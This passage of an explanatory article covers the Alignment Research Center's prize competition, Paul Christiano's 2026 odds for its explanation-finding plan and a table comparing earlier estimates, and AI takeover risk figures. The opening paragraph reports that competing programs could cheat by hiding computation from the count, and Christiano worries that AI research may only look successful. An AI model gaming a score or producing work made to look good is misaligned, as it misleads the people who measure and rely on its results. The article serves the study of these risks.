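A score also gives AI models something to exploit. ARC warned from the start that programs could cheat by altering the count of how much computation they had used. In the second phase, AIcrowd banned a long list of ways to hide computation from the count and added automated checks. People reviewed the cases these checks couldn't settle.

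Understanding the winning algorithms may be harder than finding them. ARC reserved $30,000 of the prize money for the ideas that most improve its understanding. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* asks entrants to be open about their use of language models and to label any model-written explanation they haven't checked. ARC decides these awards at its own discretion, as it did for ELK.

Christiano sees limits to relying on AI for the rest of the work. He worries that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that is good only at looking successful in the short term, just when people are too busy with emergencies to check it. He therefore thinks it is worth doing some of the thinking in advance. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view of the wider field as being that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping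 superintelligence under control, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves.

### Christiano's odds in 2026

When Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. ARC would need to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend them to models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

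He divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they found by hand, which he takes as some reason for optimism about patterns found by gradient descent.

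Christiano's 10% looks like a steep fall from the 25–50% he gave for alignment in 2021, but ARC's estimates over the years refer to different things:

| Date | What would have to happen or be true | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Someone finds an alignment algorithm with no known failure story | 25–50% |
| March 2022 | ELK has a complete worst-case solution | About 33% |
| Late 2022 | Distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable, in a way that rules out tampering | About 20% |
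| 2025 | ARC's ambitious plans succeed, in the usual estimate of its staff as Matolcsi reports it | 10–20% |
| 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary | About 10% |

The 2026 figure has a deadline, depends on one organization, and covers one method, while the 2021 figure covered any algorithm that survived the builder-breaker game. Christiano may have become more pessimistic, but the two figures aren't enough to show that.

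Even a 10% chance seems worthwhile to him. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's plan the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Christiano calls the plan "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". He thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months. This is a firmer commitment than the 2021 forecast, because ARC can now compare its estimates with sampling, first on random networks and then on trained ones. If the estimates don't beat sampling on small trained networks, that would count against the plan well before anyone could test it on a powerful AI.
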